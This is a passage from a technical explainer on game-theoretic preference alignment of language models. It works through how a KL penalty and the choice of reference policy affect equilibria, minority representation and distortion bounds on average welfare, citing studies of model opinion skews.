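Multiplying both sides by α removes it from the right-hand side. The vote, the reference and γ therefore determine which response leads, while α affects only the size of the lead. For a given skewed reference, the majority needed to overcome it depends only on γ. At γ = 0, the majority's response leads no matter how skewed the reference is.

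In the next table, 60% of raters prefer A, and γ is 0.1.

| Reference | Leading response | Other response at α = 0.1 | Other response at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A | A | B, 3.9% | B, 34.5% |
| 90% B | B | A, 23.2% | A, 44.0% |

In the top row, a larger entropy weight helps the minority. In the bottom row, the reference already favors the minority's response, so a larger weight helps the majority and reduces B's probability from 76.8% to 56.0%. At α = 0.5, doubling γ to 0.2 instead shifts probability toward the response the reference favors. B's probability falls from 34.5% to 25.4% when the reference favors A, and rises from 56.0% to 66.3% when the reference favors B.

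Separate weights also make it harder to go from single responses to views. With equal weights, we could add up the reference probabilities of all the wordings of a view. Suppose a view has N equally likely wordings, a total reference share of s, and raters who are indifferent among its wordings. Its weight before the votes is s^(γ/α) · N^(1 − γ/α), so the number of wordings matters unless γ = α. At γ = α/2, a view with 100 times as many wordings as its rival gains a factor of ten in the odds, even if both have the same number of supporters and the same reference share. An entropy bonus on exact strings therefore favors views that people can phrase in more ways, regardless of how many people hold them.

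### When a minority gets its population share

To find the penalty that gives each side its population share, set π*(A) = p in the formula with a single weight and solve for τ:

τ = (p − ½) / (logit p − logit π_ref(A)), where logit q = ln[q/(1 − q)].

Since A is the majority's response, the numerator is positive. So τ is positive only if π_ref(A) is below p, meaning the reference must give B more than the minority's share of the population. This is why no τ worked in the earlier example, which had an 80% majority and a reference that gave B only 10%. If the reference already matches the population, only an infinite τ works, and the trained policy copies the reference.

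Separate weights allow a solution in some cases where no single τ works. The same steps give

α = [p − ½ + γ logit π_ref(A)] / logit p.

In the example where no τ worked, the required α is about 0.37 when γ = 0.1. A positive α exists whenever the majority's response leads. Whether population shares are the right target is a separate question, but a developer who wanted to match them would need a different α for each prompt, even with the anchor turned off (γ = 0). The table shows the required α in that case and the result of using α = 0.25 for every prompt.

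| Raters who prefer A | Raters who prefer B | α that gives B its share | B's probability at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 0.250 | 49.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.247 | 40.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.216 | 23.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.182 | 16.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.107 | 12.3% |

No single entropy weight α gives proportional shares for every vote. If a fraction p of raters prefer a response, the game's log odds for it grow in proportion to p − ½, while proportional shares require log odds of logit p. At α = 0.25, the shares are nearly proportional when the vote is close, but a response that 1% of raters prefer appears about one time in eight. A response that nobody prefers would appear almost as often, at 11.9%. Anchoring to a reference policy adds a further error that depends on that policy.

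Reward-based training doesn't have this problem with two responses. The raters' term is already logit p divided by α, so with α = 1 and γ = 0, the policy gives each response a probability equal to the share of the population that prefers it, unless the population is unanimous.

### Changing the payoff instead

The mismatch comes from using win rates as the payoff, so a different payoff might remove it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games that replace P(y ≻ y′) with a function Ψ of it and have no regularization. When the Bradley–Terry model holds with scores r(y), the target is the preference-matching policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses, these probabilities are the vote shares.

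Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three conditions makes this policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. Every response must earn the same constant against itself, and the payoff between two different responses must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Neither the constant nor the function may depend on the number of possible responses. Under Bradley–Terry, that ratio is the odds of the vote between the two responses, so the theorem covers every smooth Ψ.

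Shi and colleagues show that a game with payoff Ψ always selects the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ is at least Ψ(½) for every majority and below Ψ(½) for every minority. Without ties, the Bradley–Terry model always has a Condorcet winner, the response with the highest score. So under any payoff that meets this condition, including the win rate and the log odds, the equilibrium puts all the probability on that response.

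The proof also rules out less natural payoffs. For the equilibrium to be unique, the target policy must have the same expected payoff against every response. Shi and colleagues shift a little of the target's probability from one response to another and require this equality to hold again. The payoff must then have the form c/x + d, where x is the ratio of target probabilities. Unless the payoff is constant, the equality also makes d depend on the number of responses, which the conditions don't allow. If the payoff is constant, every policy is an equilibrium. A payoff that depends on the number of responses can match the target, but for a language model that number is very large and unknown.

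Shi and colleagues leave the regularized game as an open question. For Bradley–Terry preferences, a short derivation shows that regularization can avoid the impossibility. As before, using the log odds of the vote as the payoff splits the game into separate reward-maximization problems. With α = 1 and γ = 0, each player maximizes its average score plus entropy, and the only solution gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y), which is the target. However, the derivation does not settle what the target should be when preferences form cycles, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define a preference-matching policy in general.

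### An entropy bonus without the reference

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already proposed that entropy bonus for reward-based training. They looked for a penalty on a response's probability that makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences. By solving a differential equation, they found that the term added to the reward must be −ln π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's responses, this term is the policy's entropy, with a fixed weight of one. The ordinary KL penalty gives the same policy only when its weight τ is 1 and the reference is uniform.

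Changing the type of divergence doesn't remove the reference's influence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the usual KL divergence with several alternatives to keep outputs more diverse. Its solution still multiplies the reference's probability by a function of the reward, so the trained policy still inherits the reference's bias, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

When Xiao and colleagues removed the reference completely, their plain method often produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is usually low for fluent text, was about 2,344 on the small OPT-1.3B model, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. On Llama-2-7B the gap was much smaller, at 7.15 against 5.48. An entropy bonus with no reference gives even meaningless strings some probability, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that these strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and are scored unreliably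 by the reward model.

Their solution restores the ordinary KL penalty, with a weight of one, for responses whose probability under the reference is below a chosen threshold. For all other responses, only the entropy term applies. In tests, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and measured the divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. It fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The Llama responses also more than doubled in average length, perhaps because there are more possible long strings than short ones.

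The threshold removes the reference's influence only among responses with high enough reference probability. Below it, the optimal policy still multiplies each response's weight by its reference probability. If the reference rarely produces any wording of a minority's view, those wordings are the most likely to fall below the threshold, where their low reference probabilities still reduce their weight in the optimal policy.

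## Games with three or more responses

With two responses, the opponent's mixture drops out of the equilibrium formula, so the reference affects the result only through its own odds. With three or more, the mixture stays in. For any two responses y and z, dividing one fixed-point formula by the other gives

ln[π*(y)/π*(z)] = ln[π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)] + [P(y ≻ π*) − P(z ≻ π*)]/τ.

The last term compares how well y and z do against everything the equilibrium policy produces, including responses other than y and z. If the reference policy gives a third response more probability, the opponent produces it more often, which helps whichever of y and z does better against it.

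### A cycle with a skewed reference

In the three-type population of Munos and colleagues, when the groups are equal in size, y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2, each by two to one. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives each response a third. If the reference policy gives y1 80% and the other two 10% each, solving the fixed-point equations numerically gives the following equilibria.

| τ | y1 | y2 (beats y1) | y3 (loses to y1) |
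|---|---|---|---|
| Reference itself | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 12.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 63.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.02 | 35.3% | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| No penalty | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The reference gives y2 and y3 equal probability. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium triples y2's probability and cuts y3's by a third, even though raters prefer y3 to y2 by two to one. If those two were the only responses, with equal reference probabilities, y3 would get 84%. But here the opponent produces y1 63% of the time, and y2 beats y1 while y3 loses to it. As a result, y2 wins 59% of comparisons against the equilibrium policy and y3 wins 44%.

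Compared with the reference policy, the regularized policy benefits type 1 raters, whose one firm preference is for y2 over y1. Compared with the policy from the game without a penalty, it benefits type 2 raters, who prefer y1 to y3 and see y1 almost twice as often. Type 3 raters lose in both comparisons because they care only that y3 is better than y2, and the regularized policy produces y2 more than four times as often as y3.

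A weaker penalty changes the order again. At τ = 0.02, y2 is the most common response, although the reference gave it only 10% and favored y1. Under a strong penalty, by contrast, the opponent is almost the reference itself, and to a first approximation

π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · [1 + (P(y ≻ π_ref) − ½)/τ].

A response then gains or loses probability depending on whether raters prefer it to what the reference usually produces. At τ = 0.5, this approximation gives y2 a probability of 12.3% and y3 7.7%, close to the exact values in the table.

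Some training methods include the reference in the opponent. In the language-model version of Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues train the model against a mixture of itself and the reference. With all the weight on the reference, the same cycle at τ = 0.1 would settle at 69%, 28% and 3%, which is even worse for y3. In their summarization tests, a large language model judge preferred the model trained with a mixing weight of 0.125 to the one trained against the reference alone in 84% of comparisons. This is evidence about summary quality, but it doesn't show how either opponent affects groups that disagree.

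### The return of the compromise

In the five-voter population of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two voters rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium puts all its probability on blue. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty of strength τ = 0.1, it puts 64.3% on blue, 5.1% on green and 30.6% on red, which every voter ranks first or second.

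Substituting the votes into the formula for two responses shows what green does to the contest between the other two:

ln[π*(blue)/π*(red)] = ln[π_ref(blue)/π_ref(red)] + [0.1 − 0.5 π*(green)]/τ.

Any probability on green helps red against blue, because red beats green unanimously while blue beats green only 60 to 40. Adding green raises red's share from 26.9% to 30.6%, even though green itself takes 5%. Adding green doesn't change the unregularized equilibrium, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues count as a merit. With the KL penalty, the equilibrium loses some of that stability, which helps the minority in this case.

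The next table keeps τ at 0.1 and changes the reference.

| Reference (red / green / blue) | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 64.3% |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 39.0% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 91.7% |
| 1% / 49.5% / 49.5% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 73.5% |

In the second row, the reference gives red and blue 10% each, and their equilibrium probabilities are almost equal even though a majority prefers blue to red. The reference's high probability on green, which nobody ranks first, nearly cancels the majority's advantage. In the fourth row, the reference already favors blue, and the compromise keeps little probability.

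In the last row, red almost disappears because the reference hardly ever produces it. The policy answers green 13 times as often as red, although all five voters prefer red to green. An unregularized equilibrium cannot favor green in this way because, as Brandl and colleagues note, a maximal lottery gives no probability to an option that all voters rank below some other option.

Red also nearly disappears when the penalty is weak. With an even reference and τ = 0.02, it gets 0.8%. So the compromise survives only if the reference produces it reasonably often and the penalty is strong enough to keep it.

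### How a very weak penalty settles ties

As τ goes to zero, the regularized equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the unregularized game. When that game has several equilibria, the reference policy determines which one it approaches. The proof relies only on the blocking inequality and on the reference giving every response nonzero probability.

Write π_τ for the equilibrium at strength τ, and let σ be any equilibrium of the unregularized game. The blocking inequality is

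P(σ ≻ π_τ) − ½ ≤ τ [KL(σ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)].

Since σ wins at least half the time against every policy, the left-hand side is at least zero. The bracket must then be at least zero, so at every τ, π_τ is no farther from the reference than σ is.

The same inequality, applied to an arbitrary policy π, bounds π's lead over π_τ by τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which goes to zero as τ does. Therefore no policy can beat the limit of π_τ, so the limit is an equilibrium of the unregularized game. By the first step, no other such equilibrium is closer to the reference. The unregularized equilibria form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex, so exactly one of them is closest to the reference, and π_τ converges to it.

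*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) traces this principle to earlier work on linear programs with an entropy penalty. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested it on five small two-player games whose equilibria are all known exactly, including a simplified poker. When Leal fixed the reference at a chosen equilibrium, self-play ended within 0.002 of the requested probability on average. In a game with two copies of the same action, a uniform reference made the copies equally likely.

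Results were less exact when the reference was not itself an equilibrium. Across 75 such references, the outcome differed from the closest equilibrium by 0.012 on average. Leal used a penalty of fixed strength, so these policies also did not fully reach equilibrium, and the two players together could still gain 0.08 to 0.25 by switching strategies. When the training step was too large, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria. The experiments support the mathematics in games small enough to solve, but they do not show that training a language model reaches the predicted point.

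Exact ties are rare in elections, and Brandl and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd and each ranks the options strictly. Ties are common among raters of text, who often have no preference between two paraphrases. Polarization also produces ties. If half the raters rank all the responses in one order and the other half in the reverse order, every pair ties and every policy is an equilibrium. The regularized equilibrium is then the reference itself at every τ, as it is with two evenly matched responses.

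The tie-break can fail to reflect information in the votes. Suppose A1 and A2 tie with each other, while A1 beats B by 90 to 10 and A2 beats B by only 60 to 40. Any mixture of A1 and A2 is an unregularized equilibrium. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, A1 gets 50.8%, A2 45.6% and B 3.6%, so A1's better record against B still gives it a larger share than A2. As τ goes to zero, B's share disappears and A1's advantage disappears with it, leaving A1 and A2 in their reference proportions.

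Reward-based training behaves similarly when several responses share the top reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple problem with several equally good answers and one bad one. It proves that two standard algorithms, run with small enough steps and no KL penalty, eventually put all the probability on one good answer. For one of these algorithms, it also proves that if the policy converges under a KL penalty of any strength, the good answers keep the same proportions as in the reference policy. Removing a weak penalty can therefore change the result far more than weakening it further.

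How weak the penalty must be to make the equilibrium hard to beat depends on the reference. Suppose a view has share s in the reference, and a policy always expresses that view in the reference's own mix of wordings. The policy's divergence from the reference is ln(1/s), so by the blocking inequality its lead over the equilibrium is at most τ ln(1/s). With τ = 0.008 and a share of 1%, the bound is 3.7 percentage points, so the policy can beat the equilibrium by very little, if at all. For a policy that always gives one exact long text with a reference probability below e^(−62.5), the bound at the same τ is uninformative because it exceeds one half, the largest possible lead.

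### One view in many wordings

With any number of competing views, as with two, only a view's total reference share matters if all its wordings tie with each other and do equally well against each rival. This is because the wordings of a view then all have the same win rate against π*.

Duplicate responses therefore matter only if they change their combined probability under the reference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, τ = 0.1, and the reference gives each response 50%. The equilibrium then gives A 73.1%. Splitting B's half of the reference between two wordings leaves A at 73.1%. But if the reference is uniform over A and two wordings of B, B's reference share rises to two thirds and A falls to 57.6%. With nine wordings of B, A falls to 23.2%, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged.

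The unregularized equilibrium is a maximal lottery and does not have this problem. Brandl and colleagues define a requirement called composition-consistency, under which adding variants of one option leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged, and the variants split their option's probability as they would in a separate vote among themselves. They prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that meets both this requirement and a second one, that a lottery chosen by two separate electorates must also be chosen when they merge. In the example, A gets 100% however many wordings of B are on the list. With the KL penalty, adding wordings can change the result, because the penalty weights each view by how often the reference expresses it.

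In reward-based RLHF, duplicates can also enter through the comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to duplicates because it is equivalent to the Borda count. The paper also notes that exact copies are unlikely in text, and that the realistic case is near-copies, such as a sentence with one adjective replaced by a synonym.

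Raters may prefer one near-copy to another, and then the two-response formula needs a correction. Suppose a share p of raters prefers every A response to every B response and the rest prefer the reverse, but they also care about wording within each view. Taking logarithms of the fixed-point formula, averaging over the policy's own A responses and then over its B responses, and subtracting gives

ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (p − ½)/τ − D_A + D_B.

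D_A is the KL divergence between the equilibrium's mix of wordings within view A and the reference's mix within that view, and D_B is the same quantity for view B. A view's share of the equilibrium falls if the reference mostly expresses it in ways that raters dislike. Moving to better wordings increases the KL penalty but wins no extra comparisons overall, because the opponent's responses expressing that view improve just as much.

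For example, suppose raters and the reference policy both split evenly between views A and B, and τ = 0.1. All of B's wordings are equally good, but half of the reference's A responses are clumsy, and raters prefer the polished half to the clumsy half by 90 to 10. View A then gets 43% of the probability instead of 50%. As τ goes to zero, A's share falls to one third, because only the polished half of its reference probability counts. A group therefore has less protection than its reference share suggests when the reference expresses its view often but badly.

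The probability of any single response is therefore a poor guide to a view's weight. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for short answers. "Computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing in context, and each takes probability from the other, so the most probable string may not express the most probable answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect as the total probability of a set of synonyms minus the probability of the one listed as an answer choice.

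In long texts, the probability of a view can be far higher than the probability of any one wording of it. Suppose a reference expresses view A 5% of the time, always with the same sentence, and view B 40% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings. The sentence for A is 125,000 times as likely as any one wording of B, yet B is eight times as common as A. Using the string probabilities in the formulas would make the reference look strongly biased toward A when it favors B.

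A developer can estimate reference shares by sampling many responses from the reference and sorting them by view. With 1,000 responses, the standard error for a view with a 20% share is about 1.3 percentage points. Rare views are harder to measure. A view with a 0.1% share will be absent from more than a third of samples of that size, and the reference's term in the formula is largest for views that rare.

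## What the guarantee on average welfare covers and leaves out

Win rates measure how many raters prefer a response, but not how much each rater gains from it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how well a method that uses only comparisons can serve raters on average. They proved that the NLHF equilibrium always achieves at least a certain fraction of the best average welfare available near the reference policy, and that reward-based RLHF can achieve far less.

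### Distortion and the model of raters

In the model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A rater picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is rater sharpness, which is the same for everyone. At β = 5, a rater picks the response they value more 99.3% of the time if the utilities are 1 and 0, and 62% of the time if they are 0.6 and 0.5. Each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, but the pool as a whole may not, because raters have different utilities.

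Noise in raters' choices is useful because it makes those choices depend on how strongly raters feel. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0, and everybody values a compromise at 0.9. At β = 5, the compromise beats A by 62 to 38, because A's supporters barely distinguish the two while B's supporters nearly always reject A. At β = 50, A's supporters almost always choose A despite its small advantage, so A beats the compromise by 60 to 40. The unregularized equilibrium then switches from the compromise to A. Average utility falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and utility for B's supporters falls from 0.9 to 0.

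Gölz and colleagues restrict training with a KL budget κ, a hard limit on how far the policy may move from the reference. A method's distortion is the highest average utility of any policy within the budget, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They assume unlimited comparisons and take the worst case over all populations, references and budgets. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means the method may lose half of the available average utility.

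### The NLHF bound and its proof

Under a budget, both players in the preference game must choose policies within κ nats of the reference. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the equilibrium is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The bound equals 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. At β = 5, the equilibrium therefore achieves at least 39% of the best average utility possible within the budget. The bound doesn't depend on the reference policy, the size of the budget, the number of responses or which pairs the raters compared.

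The proof replaces the S-shaped curve σ with straight lines. For any single rater,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) u(x) − (σ(β) − ½) u(y).

At β = 5, the two coefficients are 1.25 and 0.493. If the rater values x more than y, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left-hand side is at most 1.25(u(x) − u(y)). Lowering the coefficient on u(y) to 0.493 cannot lower this upper bound. If the rater values y more, the curve lies below the line joining its values at −β and 0, so the left-hand side is at most 0.493(u(x) − u(y)). Raising the coefficient on u(x) to 1.25 cannot lower this bound either.

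Now write W(π) for the average utility of a policy. Averaging the inequality over raters and responses gives, at β = 5,

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ 1.25 W(π) − 0.493 W(π′).

Let π be the equilibrium and π′ the policy with the highest average utility within the budget. The equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy within the budget, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore 0.493 W(π′) ≤ 1.25 W(π), and W(π′) is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times W(π).

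Developers normally use a penalty instead of a budget. With a penalty, a corollary by Gölz and colleagues guarantees that the equilibrium achieves the same fraction of the average utility of any policy that is no farther from the reference than the equilibrium is. They prove it by showing that a penalized equilibrium is also an equilibrium under a budget equal to its own divergence. The corollary also follows from the blocking inequality, which limits a policy's lead over the equilibrium to τ times its extra divergence from the reference. A policy that is no farther from the reference than the equilibrium therefore has no lead, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

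With a finite number of raters, the guarantee is weaker by an error term that shrinks as raters are added but grows as the least-compared response is compared less often. If every wording counts as a separate response, the rarest ones are almost never compared, so this version of the bound guarantees little for a language model.

### An intense minority that comparisons cannot reveal

Some loss of average welfare is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues show this with a population in which a small group values one response, A, at 1 and all others at 0, while a larger group values A at 0 and every other response at a small ε. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits evenly.

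At β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the small group has 19.9% of the raters. Its members pick A over another response 99.3% of the time, and members of the larger group do so 37.8% of the time, so raters overall pick A 50% of the time. A's average utility is 0.199, which is 2.48 times the 0.080 of any other response. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches the NLHF bound of 2.53.

If each rater makes one comparison, the data are fair coin flips whichever response is A, so no method can identify A better than by guessing, and with many responses a guess is usually wrong. NLHF therefore has the best possible worst case for such data. If each rater makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within one rater's answers. The same lower bound still applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses, to a response that loses to every other by majority.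 Without a KL limit, the NLHF equilibrium gives such a response zero probability.

With a KL penalty, these ties make the equilibrium equal to the reference policy, so the small group gets A as often as the reference policy produces it.

If the larger group's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.11, A loses every comparison by 49.1 to 50.9, and the unregularized equilibrium never produces it, although its average utility is still 2.3 times that of any other response. With τ = 0.1, the penalized equilibrium keeps A at 91% of its reference odds, so if the reference produces A 20% of the time, the model produces it 18.5% of the time. The penalty helps a minority with strong preferences and also raises average utility, but only because the reference already produced A. If the reference produced A only 0.1% of the time, the model would almost never produce it.

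### How reward-based RLHF can serve a tiny minority

A KL budget can do much more damage to reward-based RLHF. Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose minority shrinks exponentially as β grows. At β = 10, it looks like this:

| Group | Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

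C stands for a large number of equally good responses, so nearly every comparison that involves A or B is against a C response. A and B lose almost all of these comparisons, but B wins 0.050% of them and A only 0.035%. Nearly all of B's wins come from the minority, and there are just enough of them to outnumber the majority's occasional picks of A. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, even though 73% of raters prefer A when they compare the two directly.

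This matters because C, which has the highest reward and average utility, is so rare under the reference that a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat can't produce it often enough to make a difference. The reference splits almost all its probability between A and B, so always producing either one requires only 0.69 nats. RLHF therefore chooses B, with an average utility of 0.00045, when A would give 0.1. NLHF chooses A because it compares A and B directly.

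The group sizes and utilities in the construction give a loss factor of e^β/(10β), which is about 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and 22,000 at β = 15. At β = 10, RLHF serves one rater in 2,200 because the reference lacks C responses.

The example depends on C being extremely rare. When β = 10, the proof sets C's probability under the reference policy below e^(−44,000). If that probability were one in a million instead, RLHF would use much of its KL budget to raise C's probability to about 9%. Solving that version numerically shows that the best average utility is about 1.2 times RLHF's, instead of 220 times.

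*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the reference produces. It analyzes RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. In what the paper calls a representative regime of regularization strength, the distortion is proportional to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference. When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to β, as NLHF's does.

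The two papers are consistent because B is exponential in β in the construction by Gölz and colleagues, exceeding 44,000 at β = 10, and they left open what happens when the distributions match. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. For a developer who collects comparisons on the reference's own outputs, the average-utility argument for NLHF is therefore about a constant factor. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's outputs has more reason to worry about the loss.

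In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) tightened the bounds for voting rules with no reference policy. Without a KL limit, RLHF follows the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues had bounded the Borda count's distortion by the square of the NLHF figure. Alipour and Goyal lowered that bound to twice the NLHF figure, from 6.4 to 5.1 at β = 5 and from 25 to 10 at β = 10.

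The same bound holds for the Copeland rule, which picks the response that wins the most majority contests. Halpern and colleagues note that developers who take a majority vote on each pair before fitting rewards are in effect using this rule, so taking the vote does not worsen the bound.

Random dictatorship does much worse, and Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, and every rater values one of them at 0.01 and the rest at 0. At β = 5, raters' first choices are almost random, so random dictatorship produces the valuable response about once in 950 draws. The maximal lottery always produces it, because that response wins every comparison by a small margin. Choosing responses in proportion to their first-choice votes can therefore lose nearly all the available average utility, even when all raters have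 the same utilities.

### How far a KL budget reaches

The NLHF guarantee compares the equilibrium only with policies that are close enough to the reference. This is a low standard for a response that the reference rarely produces. The table shows the highest probability that a policy within a given budget can assign to a response, and the budget needed to produce that response every time.

| Reference probability | Highest with 0.1 nats | Highest with 1 nat | Budget needed for 100% |
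|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 6.9 nats |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 4.6 nats |
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 2.3 nats |

Suppose every rater values a response R at 1 and everything else at 0, and the reference policy produces R 1% of the time. The best policy within a KL budget of 0.1 nats produces R 8% of the time, so its average utility is 0.08. The NLHF equilibrium is the same policy, so the ratio of its average utility to the benchmark is 1. However, 92% of its responses are worthless to every rater, and a policy that always produced R, which the budget rules out, would have an average utility of 1.

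The penalized version behaves the same way. At β = 5, the equilibrium produces R 58% of the time when τ = 0.1 and 2.6% when τ = 0.5. Each policy does as well as the best policy at the same distance from the reference. A stronger penalty lowers both the equilibrium's average utility and the benchmark, so their ratio does not reflect the loss.

Gölz and colleagues point out that if distortion were defined with a benchmark that moved with the trained policy, a method that always returned the reference would score a perfect 1. They therefore define it with a fixed budget. Their corollary for the penalized game still uses a moving benchmark, and as τ grows it eventually compares the reference only with itself.

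A weaker guarantee does cover more distant policies. The straight-line argument also gives a lower limit on win rates, and combining it with the blocking inequality yields, at β = 5,

W(π*) ≥ 0.395 W(π) − 0.8 τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for every policy π, however far it is from the reference. In the example, always producing R has an average utility of 1 and a divergence of 4.6 nats. At τ = 0.008, the last term is only 0.03, so the equilibrium must have an average utility of at least 0.36. At τ = 0.1, the last term is 0.37 and the guarantee falls to 0.03. At τ = 0.5, it is negative and guarantees nothing. With a weak penalty, then, the reference can hide only very rare responses from the guarantee, whereas a strong one can hide a response that everyone wants.

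### Why the average does not protect a group

The proof relies on the equilibrium winning at least half of its comparisons across all raters combined. Within a single group, the equilibrium may lose almost every comparison, and the proof then gives no lower bound on that group's average welfare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, likewise note that the guarantee "does not extend to subgroups of users".

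Suppose 80% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 20% value B at 1 and A at 0. With β = 5 and τ = 0.1, the reference alone decides how the minority fares:

| Reference probability of B | Equilibrium probability of B | Minority's average utility | Average utility of all raters | Ratio to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 90% | 32% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1 |

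The minority's utility differs by a factor of more than 50 between the two rows, yet the equilibrium meets its benchmark exactly in both. In the first row, the average could hardly be higher, because always answering A also gives 0.80. In the second row, policies that favor A more strongly would have a higher average, but the benchmark excludes them because they are farther from the reference.

If the two groups are the same size and feel equally strongly, every mixture of A and B has an average utility of one half, so the average doesn't show how each group fares. In this case the regularized equilibrium matches the reference policy, and the average stays at one half however skewed that policy is.

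Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to measure how the loss can vary between groups. They simulated one comparison per person for training and held out other ratings to measure utility. For each group, they divided the average utility its members would get from the best single mixture of coffees for that group by the average utility they received. The worst-off group's ratio averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under a method that gives different groups different mixtures. These losses are modest, but disagreement about coffee is probably a poor guide to disagreement about politics or religion.

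The model's assumption that all raters have the same β can also hide a group's losses. Suppose members of one group value B at 1 and A at 0, but they answer hastily, with a β of 1 instead of 5. They then pick B 73% of the time instead of 99%, and the group's effect on the overall win rate falls by about half. In the comparison data, they look like people with a mild preference, so the equilibrium gives them less weight, and the guarantee no longer holds for their actual utilities.

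Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population, and they list fairness among the questions their framework leaves open.

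## Whose views the reference policy carries, and what experiments have measured

The examples so far assumed a reference share. In practice, the share comes from whichever model the developer picks as the reference, so a group's protection depends on that choice. The reference can be a pretrained model or a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the two can differ a good deal even when the SFT model started from the pretrained one.

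### How surveys measure a model's views

Most studies borrow questions from opinion surveys. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model, record how often it gives each answer, and compute the distance between its answers and those of a group of people. One common distance, Wasserstein-1, is the average number of scale points that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a group splits evenly between 1 and 4 on a four-point scale, and the model splits evenly between 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so comparing averages would show no difference, even though the model never gives an answer that anyone in the group gave. The Wasserstein-1 distance is one point, because each of the model's answers must move one point to match the group's distribution.

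Early studies of this kind mostly described models that had already gone through preference training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) summarizes two of them. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models tuned on human feedback lean left relative to US demographic groups and poorly reflect the views of people aged 65 and over. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers resemble opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries more than opinions elsewhere. Later work found similar skews. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which five GPT models came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, even when the prompt specified a different cultural context. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports consistently poor alignment with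 Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar, and finds that the models resemble one another. A skew measured after preference training could come from the reference policy, the raters or both.

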